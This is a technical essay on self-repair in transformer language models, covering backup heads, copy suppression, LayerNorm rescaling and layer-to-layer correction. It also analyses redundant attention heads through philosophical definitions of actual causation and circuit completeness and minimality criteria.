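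Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair in circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. That is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete on average. But they concede that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow tasks, which researchers usually choose for circuit analysis. The 5% loss on the Mary-and-John task is a good example, and it led Wang and colleagues to add a completeness test for circuits.

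### Repair by suppressing less

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does and, through that, a large part of the repair in GPT-2 small. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the right answer, "war". McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general web text.

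On the Mary-and-John task, the name movers favour a name that is already in the prompt, so 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it. When the name movers are gone, there is less to suppress. To measure how much this contributes to repair, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The component's share of the repair is

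$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two suppressing heads accounted for 39%. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the matching figure mentions only those in layer 9. The exact share may depend on which heads were ablated, but it is clearly large.

When the name movers copy "Mary", the suppressing heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the suppressing heads subtract less from the "Mary" logit and the backup heads add more to it. Both changes raise the logit difference.

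It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the most obvious candidate, the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary", from the name movers' output, most backup heads barely changed. Some other part of that output must be suppressing them.

MLPs also contain neurons that partly cancel a head's output and do so less once the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

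### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda also found repair for heads in the last layer of models where nothing follows those heads except the final LayerNorm. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new factor $S'$ is smaller, and every contribution that remains counts for more. For a head with no later heads or MLPs, the new logit is

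$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta DE_{\text{head}}\big),$$

so the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, even though the head's contribution was positive.

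Ablating a helpful head tends to shorten the residual stream because the head usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing can change the length the most, which is another reason to be wary of it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of rescaling at about 30%. For each selected token, they divided the repair due to rescaling by the head's direct effect, set negative values to 0 and values above 100% to 100%, and averaged the results. Setting negative values to 0 raises the average. For example, two tokens at −40% and +40% would average 0 before the adjustment and 20% after it. The paper also describes the result both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the repair, which are different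 quantities. If later components restored 60% of the direct effect and rescaling alone restored 30%, rescaling would account for half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, which seems right.

Rescaling matters less when the metric is a logit difference. With a difference of 3.5 and the same ratio of 1.02, it adds only 0.07. It also can't change which name has the higher logit, since it multiplies the difference by a positive number. This may help explain why Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to rescaling. They measured a gap between the logits of two sets of answers, and their interventions changed one or two neurons by a naturally occurring amount.

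Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, with little increase in prediction error. Rescaling can't repair anything in these models, so repeating the name-mover knockout in them would be a cleaner test of how much the heads and MLPs repair on their own. However, the fine-tuning might also have altered the backup heads.

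### Substitutes and brakes

Repair can come from a substitute that performs the function, from a head that stops suppressing the answer, or from rescaling of the remaining outputs. Only a substitute makes the function redundant. Head 10.7 raises the logit difference when it stops suppressing "Mary", but it could not produce the answer itself. A small ablation effect therefore does not show that another head can perform the function.

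Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the function in question. When the name movers are ablated, 11.10 suppresses "Mary" less, but it doesn't take over their function. When 10.7 is ablated, "Mary" is still strongly favoured by the time 11.10 runs, and McDougall and colleagues found that 11.10 often suppresses it more, which compensates for the loss. 11.10 is therefore a backup for suppressing copied words.

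A brake can return only as much as it was subtracting, which gives its share of the repair a ceiling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used this idea in an exact account of repair on the Mary-and-John task. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the name, and wrote the loss at the output as

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution removed, $R$ is the reduction in suppression by the copy-suppressing heads, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which $R$ accounted for 0.32, $B$ for 0.51 and $N$ for 0.14. The copy-suppressing heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so most of their suppression was already gone after ten heads were removed. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, $B$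 was at least twice as large as $R$.

$B$ is a net figure in which gains and losses cancel, so it does not measure the work of substitutes alone. It also includes MLPs, which may contain brakes of their own. Separating substitutes from brakes requires comparing each component's contribution before and after the ablation. A substitute's contribution goes from roughly zero to positive, and a brake's goes from negative towards zero. Ablating a suspected substitute along with the original heads then shows whether it was sustaining the answer.

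Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. The bottom row of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they removed about 0.8 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model (logits) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Direct contribution removed (logits) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss at the output (logits) | −0.05 | 0.38 |
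| Share of the removed amount left after the brake relaxes | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder offset by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |

The small model repaired slightly more than it lost. The large one, despite having more heads, repaired only about a quarter of its loss, because there was less suppression to lift and its other heads responded less. The trend also appeared in the OPT family, but the evidence covers a single task. McGrath and colleagues found much more repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they removed whole layers and tested factual recall.

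Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They gave four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted the signal by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line,

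$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so their contribution rose as the signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the doses in between fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

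The straight line is good evidence against a component that stays idle until the signal drops below a threshold, but weaker evidence against substitutes, as two hypothetical components show.

| Component | own | γ | Contribution in the intact model (λ = 1) | Contribution with the signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradual substitute | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Both have the same slope and repair 2 logits, and they differ only in the value of "own". The four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, oppose the verdict in the intact model, so they are brakes. Negative slopes alone don't show whether the heads in GPT-2 small are substitutes or brakes, but McDougall and colleagues saw several heads there go from little effect to a clearly positive one. On the current evidence, the name task involves both substitutes and brakes.

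### Why a model would repair itself

Some self-repair can be explained without assuming that training prepares a model for ablation, which doesn't happen in normal use. Rescaling is a by-product of the arithmetic. Suppressive heads can be useful in ordinary runs, and McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found that in the smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, and that suppression broadly grew along with this excess during training. They did not intervene on the models, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It is harder to explain why models have substitute heads.

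Wang and colleagues proposed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's values to zero so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout and said that this disproved the hypothesis. Their result shows that repair doesn't require dropout, and the Pythia models, also trained without it, support the same conclusion. But dropout may still produce more or better backups. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout and repeating the knockout on both, which none of these studies did.

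McGrath and colleagues instead conjectured that self-repair arises from "natural dropout", in which training itself occasionally breaks a component. A model with spares would lose less performance when this happens, even though the spares have no use later. Evidence for this would be components that fail abruptly during training, followed by a stronger response from the heads that later act as backups.

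Rushing and Nanda cautiously favour the idea of iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. On this view, several heads can move names. The first to detect that a name is needed moves it and leaves a signal that keeps later heads from moving it again. If a researcher removes that head, the name is still needed, and a later head moves it.

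Some of the evidence fits the idea that a head's output includes a "done" signal. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. This result is not fully independent of the ablation results, because the change amounts to zeroing everything between the two groups, including the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as expected if that output includes the signal. Backup heads respond to something other than the direction for "Mary", which is also compatible with a "done" signal, but none of these studies isolated the signal.

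However, Rushing and Nanda note that heads tracking the previous word don't seem to get repaired, and that some circuits need particular heads to act in a fixed order. Iterative inference may therefore describe only some functions.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whole layers in undamaged models by comparing the vectors that layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). In the OLMo models, this pattern was absent early in training and was learned gradually.

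Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in a direction similar to the missing output, especially in earlier layers. The relationship was close to linear, as in the results of Ahmad and colleagues, so the same response can look like correction in a normal run and like repair after an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's whole contribution creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause. Their explanation is that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test it.

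Correction between adjacent layers was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, which Patrawala and colleagues tentatively connect to dropout in those models' designs. The model families differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about dropout. Backup heads were found in a GPT-2 model, so correction between adjacent layers is unlikely to explain them.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) looks for the cause of the Hydra effect in the training data. It tracks the effect as it emerges in toy models and connects it to hierarchical structure in the data. Its score for a head is the largest change in influence at any later layer after the head's output is set to zero. That score could rise because a later layer takes over the head's function, or just as easily because the head had been suppressing that layer. The result may therefore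 do more to explain why later layers respond to ablation than why a model has backup heads.

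## Which head caused the output: overdetermination and preemption

GPT-2 small can still answer the Mary-and-John prompts without its three name movers, but those heads may have produced the answer in the intact run. Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied problems like this as "actual causation", the question of what caused one particular event. Their definitions are useful because researchers can turn most of them into experiments on heads.

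### The counterfactual test

Drawing on David Hume, Lewis (1973) says in *Causation* that if two events both occurred, the later one depends causally on the earlier one when the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. Ablating one head and checking whether the model's answer changes applies the same test.

A standard example shows where the test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim. If the rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, so the shattering depends on neither. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate at once and each is enough for the effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the bottle has already shattered when Billy's gets there. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it.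 This is preemption, in which one cause operates and another doesn't, but would have been enough if the first had been absent.

The same two cases can arise with heads. Let $A$ be 1 if head A writes "Mary" and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for $B$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers "Mary". Either head is enough, so

$$Y = \max(A, B).$$

In the overdetermined case, both heads write the name on the clean prompt. In the preempted case, B is a backup that writes only when A does not:

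$$B = \min(R,\; 1 - A).$$

Here $R$ is 1 if B is ready, meaning its inputs contain everything it needs to find the name. On the clean prompt $A = 1$ and $R = 1$, so $B = 0$. Setting $A$ to 0 leaves $Y$ at 1 in both cases, even though before this change B was writing the answer in one case and nothing in the other.

For Lewis, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first. This handles some cases of preemption. Suppose A's output both adds to the "Mary" logit and keeps B inactive, and count the addition as a separate event. Without the addition alone, B would still have been inactive and the model would not have answered "Mary". The answer therefore depends on the addition, which depends on A's output, so A is a cause. Lewis's reply to preemption, reprinted with *Postscripts to "Causation"*, has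 this form. Path patching A's connection to the output is one way to test whether the answer depends on the addition.

The chain from Suzy's throw doesn't reach the broken bottle, because Billy's rock would still have broken it if hers had vanished just before impact. The chain doesn't help with overdetermination either, because B's contribution is enough whatever happens to A's. Doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

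### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has taken over the counterfactual theory along with its problems. The part of the argument about redundancy has four steps:

1. Most causal methods in the field change one component at a time and count it as a cause if the output changes.
2. If several components are each enough for an effect, changing one of them has little effect on the output.
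3. Redundancy is common in neural networks.
4. These methods therefore miss many causes, and it is unclear how many or of what kind.

The evidence for the third step is the weakest. Mueller notes that researchers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. Like the 2019 pruning studies, this doesn't show that two parts of the original network were each enough to produce the output on a given prompt.

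Mueller also points out that two components can look redundant only because the prompts are not varied enough. One neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, and both might lead the model to name a country. If every question contained both kinds of term, removing either neuron alone would change little. More varied prompts would show that their functions differ.

Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption and considers them easier to find than overdetermining causes. To find backup heads, a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for others that begin to affect the output. Overdetermination offers no obvious starting point, so the researcher has to search through sets of components, and there are too many sets to test them all.

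Mueller's claim that simple ablation would discover the operating cause in a case of preemption is true only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the operating head does not change the output, just as stopping Suzy's throw would not have saved the bottle.

Mueller's remedy is to use both removal and injection. A researcher would keep a component if removing it weakens the behaviour, or if injecting a high activation where it is normally inactive produces the behaviour. This generalises Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use noising and denoising, and it would find both heads in the overdetermined case. To find a backup head, a researcher has to inject its output from a run in which it is active, such as one with the usual heads ablated. Ordinary denoising isn't enough because it copies the output from the clean run, where the backup is idle and has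 written nothing useful.

The combined rule is good for finding heads that *can* produce the answer, but it doesn't identify the heads that did. Injecting B's output produces "Mary" even if B was inactive in the run the researcher wants to explain. By the same rule, Billy's throw would count as a cause of the bottle breaking even if Suzy had already broken it.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller replies that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic and bias the overall picture. The second is that overdetermination is a problem only for yes-or-no causation, whereas effects in neural networks come in degrees. Mueller accepts that degrees make partial causes easier to handle. But a group of components can still have nearly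 the same effect together as each has alone, and researchers usually apply a threshold, which again sorts components into causes and non-causes.

The reply about thresholds is convincing about how researchers report effects, but it gives no reason to expect the effects themselves to overlap so heavily. Mueller concedes that simultaneous overdetermination had not been shown in large language models. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own.

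A year later, Chen and colleagues found OR gates in GPT-2 small. Removing one head's connection into such a gate did little damage. The removal doesn't change the other heads' inputs, so they can't have changed their outputs to compensate. Unless later parts of the model repaired the damage, the other heads must already have been supplying enough input to the receiving component, which means it was overdetermined. This is reasonable evidence that overdetermination occurs inside a language model, though the model was small and the task narrow. Additive connections contributed much more to the output, as Mueller would have expected.

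Despite these problems, Mueller recommends keeping the counterfactual approach. Researchers can set any component of a neural network to any value and rerun the same case, which they can't do in a clinical trial. This makes more complex counterfactual definitions practical, at least for a few heads at a time.

### Mackie's INUS conditions

An older approach defines causes through sufficient conditions. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because a fire also needs flammable material and no working sprinkler nearby. Together with those conditions it was sufficient, and those conditions would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient*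 but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if, for some $X$ and $T$,

$$(A \wedge X) \vee T$$

is necessary and sufficient for $P$, while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. For the short circuit, $X$ stands for the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and $T$ for all the other ways a fire could start. For head A, $X$ is the machinery that turns the head's output into a word, and $T$ is head B together with the same machinery. Both heads are therefore INUS conditions of the answer.

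An INUS condition is not necessarily a cause. Mackie suggests that "A caused P" often also implies that $A$ and $X$ were present and that $T$ was absent. In the overdetermined case, heads A and B were each present when the other wrote the name. The last requirement therefore fails for both, and on this reading neither caused the answer. Mackie doesn't apply this requirement to every causal statement, and notes that in special cases a cause may be redundant.

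For preemption, the verdict depends on how one describes the alternative, $T$. If $T$ is "B writes the name", it was absent, so A caused the answer. If $T$ is "B is ready" ($R = 1$), it was present, so A fails the test. B's readiness also guarantees the answer, since either A writes the name or B does. Lewis made the related complaint about definitions of this type that a preempted cause can belong to a minimal sufficient condition without having caused anything.

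Another of Mackie's examples applies to heads in earlier layers. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was, because it led to both. A head whose output determines which name both A and B copy plays the same role as the injury. It may be necessary even though neither A nor B is necessary on its own.

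### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, whose journal version appeared in 2005, describe a situation by a set of variables and by equations that determine each variable from the others. The two equations for heads A and B above are an example. Halpern and Pearl's idea is that an effect may depend on its cause only under some contingency, with other variables set to particular values. They call $X = x$ an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions, where $X$ may be one variable or several:

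- **AC1.** $X = x$ and the event both occurred.
- **AC2.** The variables divide into a group $Z$, which includes $X$, and a group $W$ of all the others. For some values $x'$ and $w'$, (a) the event does not occur if $X = x'$ and $W = w'$, and (b) the event still occurs if $X$ keeps its actual value $x$, even if one sets any part of $W$ to $w'$ and holds any part of $Z$ at its actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

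Part (b) of AC2 prevents the contingency from doing the causal work itself. With $A = B = 1$ and $Y = \max(A, B)$, the definition applies to head A as follows:

1. Head A wrote "Mary" and the model answered "Mary", so AC1 holds.
2. Let $W$ contain only $B$, and choose the contingency $B = 0$.
3. With $A = 0$ and $B = 0$, $Y = 0$. Part (a) holds.
4. With $A = 1$, $Y = 1$ whether $B$ is 0 or keeps its actual value of 1. Part (b) holds.
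5. $A = 1$ concerns a single variable, so nothing smaller could be the cause and AC3 holds.

Head A is therefore a cause of the answer, and so is B, by the same steps. The pair is not a cause, because each head is already a cause on its own. Steps 3 and 4 are the denoising test, since they compare the answer when A is on with the answer when A is off, while B stays off.

Ten years later, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced AC2 with a simpler condition, under which other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. $X = x$ meets this condition if changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ prevents the event while some set of variables $W$, possibly empty, is held at its actual values.

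In the same example, setting $A$ to 0 leaves $Y$ at $\max(0, 1) = 1$. The new AC2 lets us hold $B$ only at its actual value of 1, which makes no difference, so $A$ alone is not a cause. The same is true of $B$. Setting both to 0 gives $Y = 0$, so the pair meets the new AC2, and it meets AC3 because neither head meets AC2 alone. The pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each head part of a cause.

If the model needed both heads, with $Y = \min(A, B)$, removing either one would change the answer, and both definitions would count each head as a cause. The 2005 definition therefore counts each head as a cause whether the model needs both or either one is enough, while the 2015 definition distinguishes the two cases. The 2015 definition seems preferable for localisation, since these cases imply very different claims about where a function is.

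### Backup heads under the 2015 definition

In the preempted case, $A = 1$, $R = 1$ and $B = 0$. Setting $A$ to 0 and letting the other variables respond gives $B = 1$ and $Y = 1$, so the model still gives the answer. But the 2015 definition allows us to hold $B$ at its actual value of 0. With $A = 0$ and $B = 0$, $Y$ is 0, so A is a cause of the answer. B's readiness is not a cause, because A writes the name whatever $R$ is. Halpern reaches the same conclusion about the rocks by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

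The corresponding experiment ablates the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the clean run. If every other component is also held at its clean output, the result is the direct effect defined earlier. If only the backup heads are held fixed, the MLPs and the final rescaling can still respond to the ablation. Both versions are allowed because any set of variables may be held fixed. The name movers can therefore be causes of the answer "Mary" even though ablating them barely changes it.

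Whether each name mover is a cause or only part of one depends on the event the researcher wants to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three name movers each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds a fixed 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If the event is a difference above 3, removing any one name mover prevents it, so each is a cause. If the event is a difference above 1, removing one leaves 2.5 and removing two leaves 1.5, so only removing all three prevents it. The three together are then the cause, and each is part of it.

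The definition also has a weakness that matters for self-repair. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of survival, even though that action also led to the only threat.

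The first section's toy model, in which a later component always cancels $x$, has the same structure. If $x$ changes from 2 to 0 while the later output stays at $-2$, the result changes from 0 to $-2$. By the 2015 definition, $x = 2$ is therefore a cause of the result being 0, even though changing $x$ has no effect on the result when the later output can change with it.

One possible repair is to exclude far-fetched contingencies. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already combined the earlier definition with a theory of what normally happens. A poisoning that goes ahead without the antidote contradicts the assassin's motive, so one would disregard it. In neural networks, however, it is also abnormal for a backup head to stay inactive when the usual heads are removed, so a strict rule would exclude the experiment that identifies the name movers as causes.

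### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number, building on an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values one has to change before the event depends on $X$, then $X$'s degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

If $X$ is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. In the overdetermined case, the answer depends on $A$ once $B$ changes from 1 to 0. That is one change, so $A$'s degree is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and $B$'s is also 1/2. If the model needs both heads, no change is necessary and each has a degree of 1.

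If $n$ heads are active and any $m$ of them are enough, a given head becomes critical after $n - m$ of the others are switched off, so its degree of responsibility is $1/(n - m + 1)$. In Chockler and Halpern's example, an election is won by 11 votes to 0 where six are enough, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of the credit. They also don't measure how much each head contributes. A degree of 1/2 means that one other component has to change before this one becomes critical. The measure is therefore more useful for describing redundancy than for dividing a function among heads.

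In the preempted case, holding B at its actual value of 0 requires no change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1 and that of B's readiness is 0. Chockler and Halpern note that the equivalent contingency for the rocks is rather unreasonable, because it requires Billy to throw accurately and miss. If one rules it out, the only option is to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. For heads, the corresponding change would be to remove the information that makes B ready, and A's degree would also fall to 1/2. The name movers' degree of responsibility therefore depends on whether one accepts a run in which the backups stay inactive despite inputs that would normally activate them.

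### Choosing variables and contrast values

All these verdicts depend on which variables are included. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the situation is better. But it can also make a verdict easy to change. In the overdetermined case, suppose a later MLP contains one neuron that is active when only A writes the name, another when only B does, and a third when both do. The model answers "Mary" if any of them is active. On the clean prompt, only the third is active. If a researcher includes these neurons as variables, holds the first two at 0 and switches A off, the third neuron also switches off and the answer disappears. Head A is now a cause on its own under the 2015 definition, although without interventions on the neurons, $Y$ is still 1 whenever either head writes the name.

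Halpern defends this result for a forest fire with two causes, arguing that someone who includes such variables cares about how the fire came about. In a neural network, the neurons exist whether or not anyone includes them, so a researcher has less freedom in choosing variables than in a story about a fire. But the researcher still decides whether to describe the model by its heads, its neurons or directions in the residual stream, and should report that choice with the verdict.

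Whether an action counts as part of a cause can also depend on the values that a variable could have taken. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the 2015 definition, Jane's action is part of the cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given only a half or a full dose, but not if Julie could also have given none. It seems odd that Jane's role depends on what Julie might have done instead.

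Ablation methods create the same problem. Suppose the model answers "Mary" if heads A and B contribute at least 2 in total, and on this prompt A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. Ablating A replaces its contribution with 0. The table shows the verdict for two possible replacements for B's contribution.

| Replacement for B | Answer without A | Answer without B | Answer without both | Cause under the 2015 definition |
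|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output, which contributes 1 | "Mary" | "Mary" | Not "Mary" | A and B together |
| Zero | "Mary" | Not "Mary" | Not "Mary" | B alone |

A's output is the same in both rows, yet it is part of the cause in one and not in the other.

Dyrkolbotn argues that one should treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports this, and shows that both versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition can violate this principle. For attention heads, comparing B's contribution before and after A is ablated provides such evidence. A preempted B if B contributes nearly nothing in the intact run and much more after the ablation. If B contributes the same amount in both runs, the two heads were acting together. Several of the backup heads in GPT-2 small already copied "Mary" to some extent before the ablation, so a real case may fall between preemption and acting together.

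### From one prompt to many

These definitions concern single events, such as the answer "Mary" on one prompt, but a localisation claim covers a range of inputs. Lewis restricted his analysis to particular cases and warned that causal generalisations are ambiguous. For example, "head A causes the right answer on these prompts" could mean that A is a cause on at least one of them, that A is a cause whenever the right answer appears, or that A causes the right answer whenever it writes the name. Suppose the model answers 100 prompts correctly, with head A as the only cause on 60 and head B as the only cause on the other 40. The first and weakest reading is then true of both heads, and the second is true of neither.

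A researcher would therefore have to apply the definition prompt by prompt and report how often each head is a cause, part of a cause or neither. An average effect could be the same whether two heads both contribute on every prompt or each contributes on different prompts. Averages take less computation, however. Halpern proves that even deciding whether one variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A search through all the heads in a model would have to rely on shortcuts.

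Knowing whether a head caused the output on past runs also isn't enough to predict what it will do on new prompts. Halpern and Pearl describe their definition as retrospective because it assumes that all the relevant facts about a case are known. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text without any ablation, so a head that was only a backup on one prompt can cause the answer on another.

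## Criteria for sets of heads

When several heads can each produce the answer, a localisation claim has to name a set of heads, and it needs a test that an incomplete set would fail. An incomplete set can pass a test of faithfulness, which compares the set run alone with the whole model. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which run in parallel and share no heads. The model gives the right answer if either circuit works. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful because it gives the right answer every time when run alone, yet it is only half of the mechanism.

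### Completeness and minimality

Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in $S$ run normally and all other heads output their means. Let $M$ be the set of all heads and $C$ the proposed circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every set of heads $K$ inside it, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In words, one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and the two should still match. If $K$ is empty, the formula gives the ordinary faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

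Suppose $F$ is 4 when at least one of the parallel circuits is intact and 0 otherwise. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$, we can choose $K = C_1$. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, so it scores 0, but the model still has $C_2$ and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, the largest possible. The combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ passes for every choice of $K$.

The whole model is also complete, of course, so we need a second criterion to exclude heads that do nothing. A circuit is minimal if, for every head $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

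$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first is essential when heads are redundant. In $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one head of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact. If we first remove $C_2$, removing any head of $C_1$ destroys the behaviour, because its heads work in series.

Completeness is harder to confirm than minimality. Confirming completeness requires testing every choice of $K$, and a single failure refutes it. Minimality requires only one suitable choice of $K$ for each head.

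### How the 26-head circuit fared

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. "S-inhibition" heads then make the name movers attend less to it. The remaining heads are the name movers, their eight backups and the two negative heads that lower the right name's logit. Run alone, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56.

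A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a few. They chose $K$ at random, by taking a whole class such as all the name movers, or by a greedy search. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random and added the one with the largest effect to $K$.

The incompleteness scores were small for random sets and for whole classes. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The others were similar mixtures, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

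According to the published pseudocode, the search picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score, rather than the one that most widens the gap between circuit and model. A search that directly maximized the gap could find larger failures. The definition above requires a small score for every $K$, so the circuit is incomplete.

It did better on minimality. The table shows some of the published results, with the change in score as a share of 3.56.

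| Head $v$ | Class | Heads removed first ($K$) | Score before removing $v$ | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup | All other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

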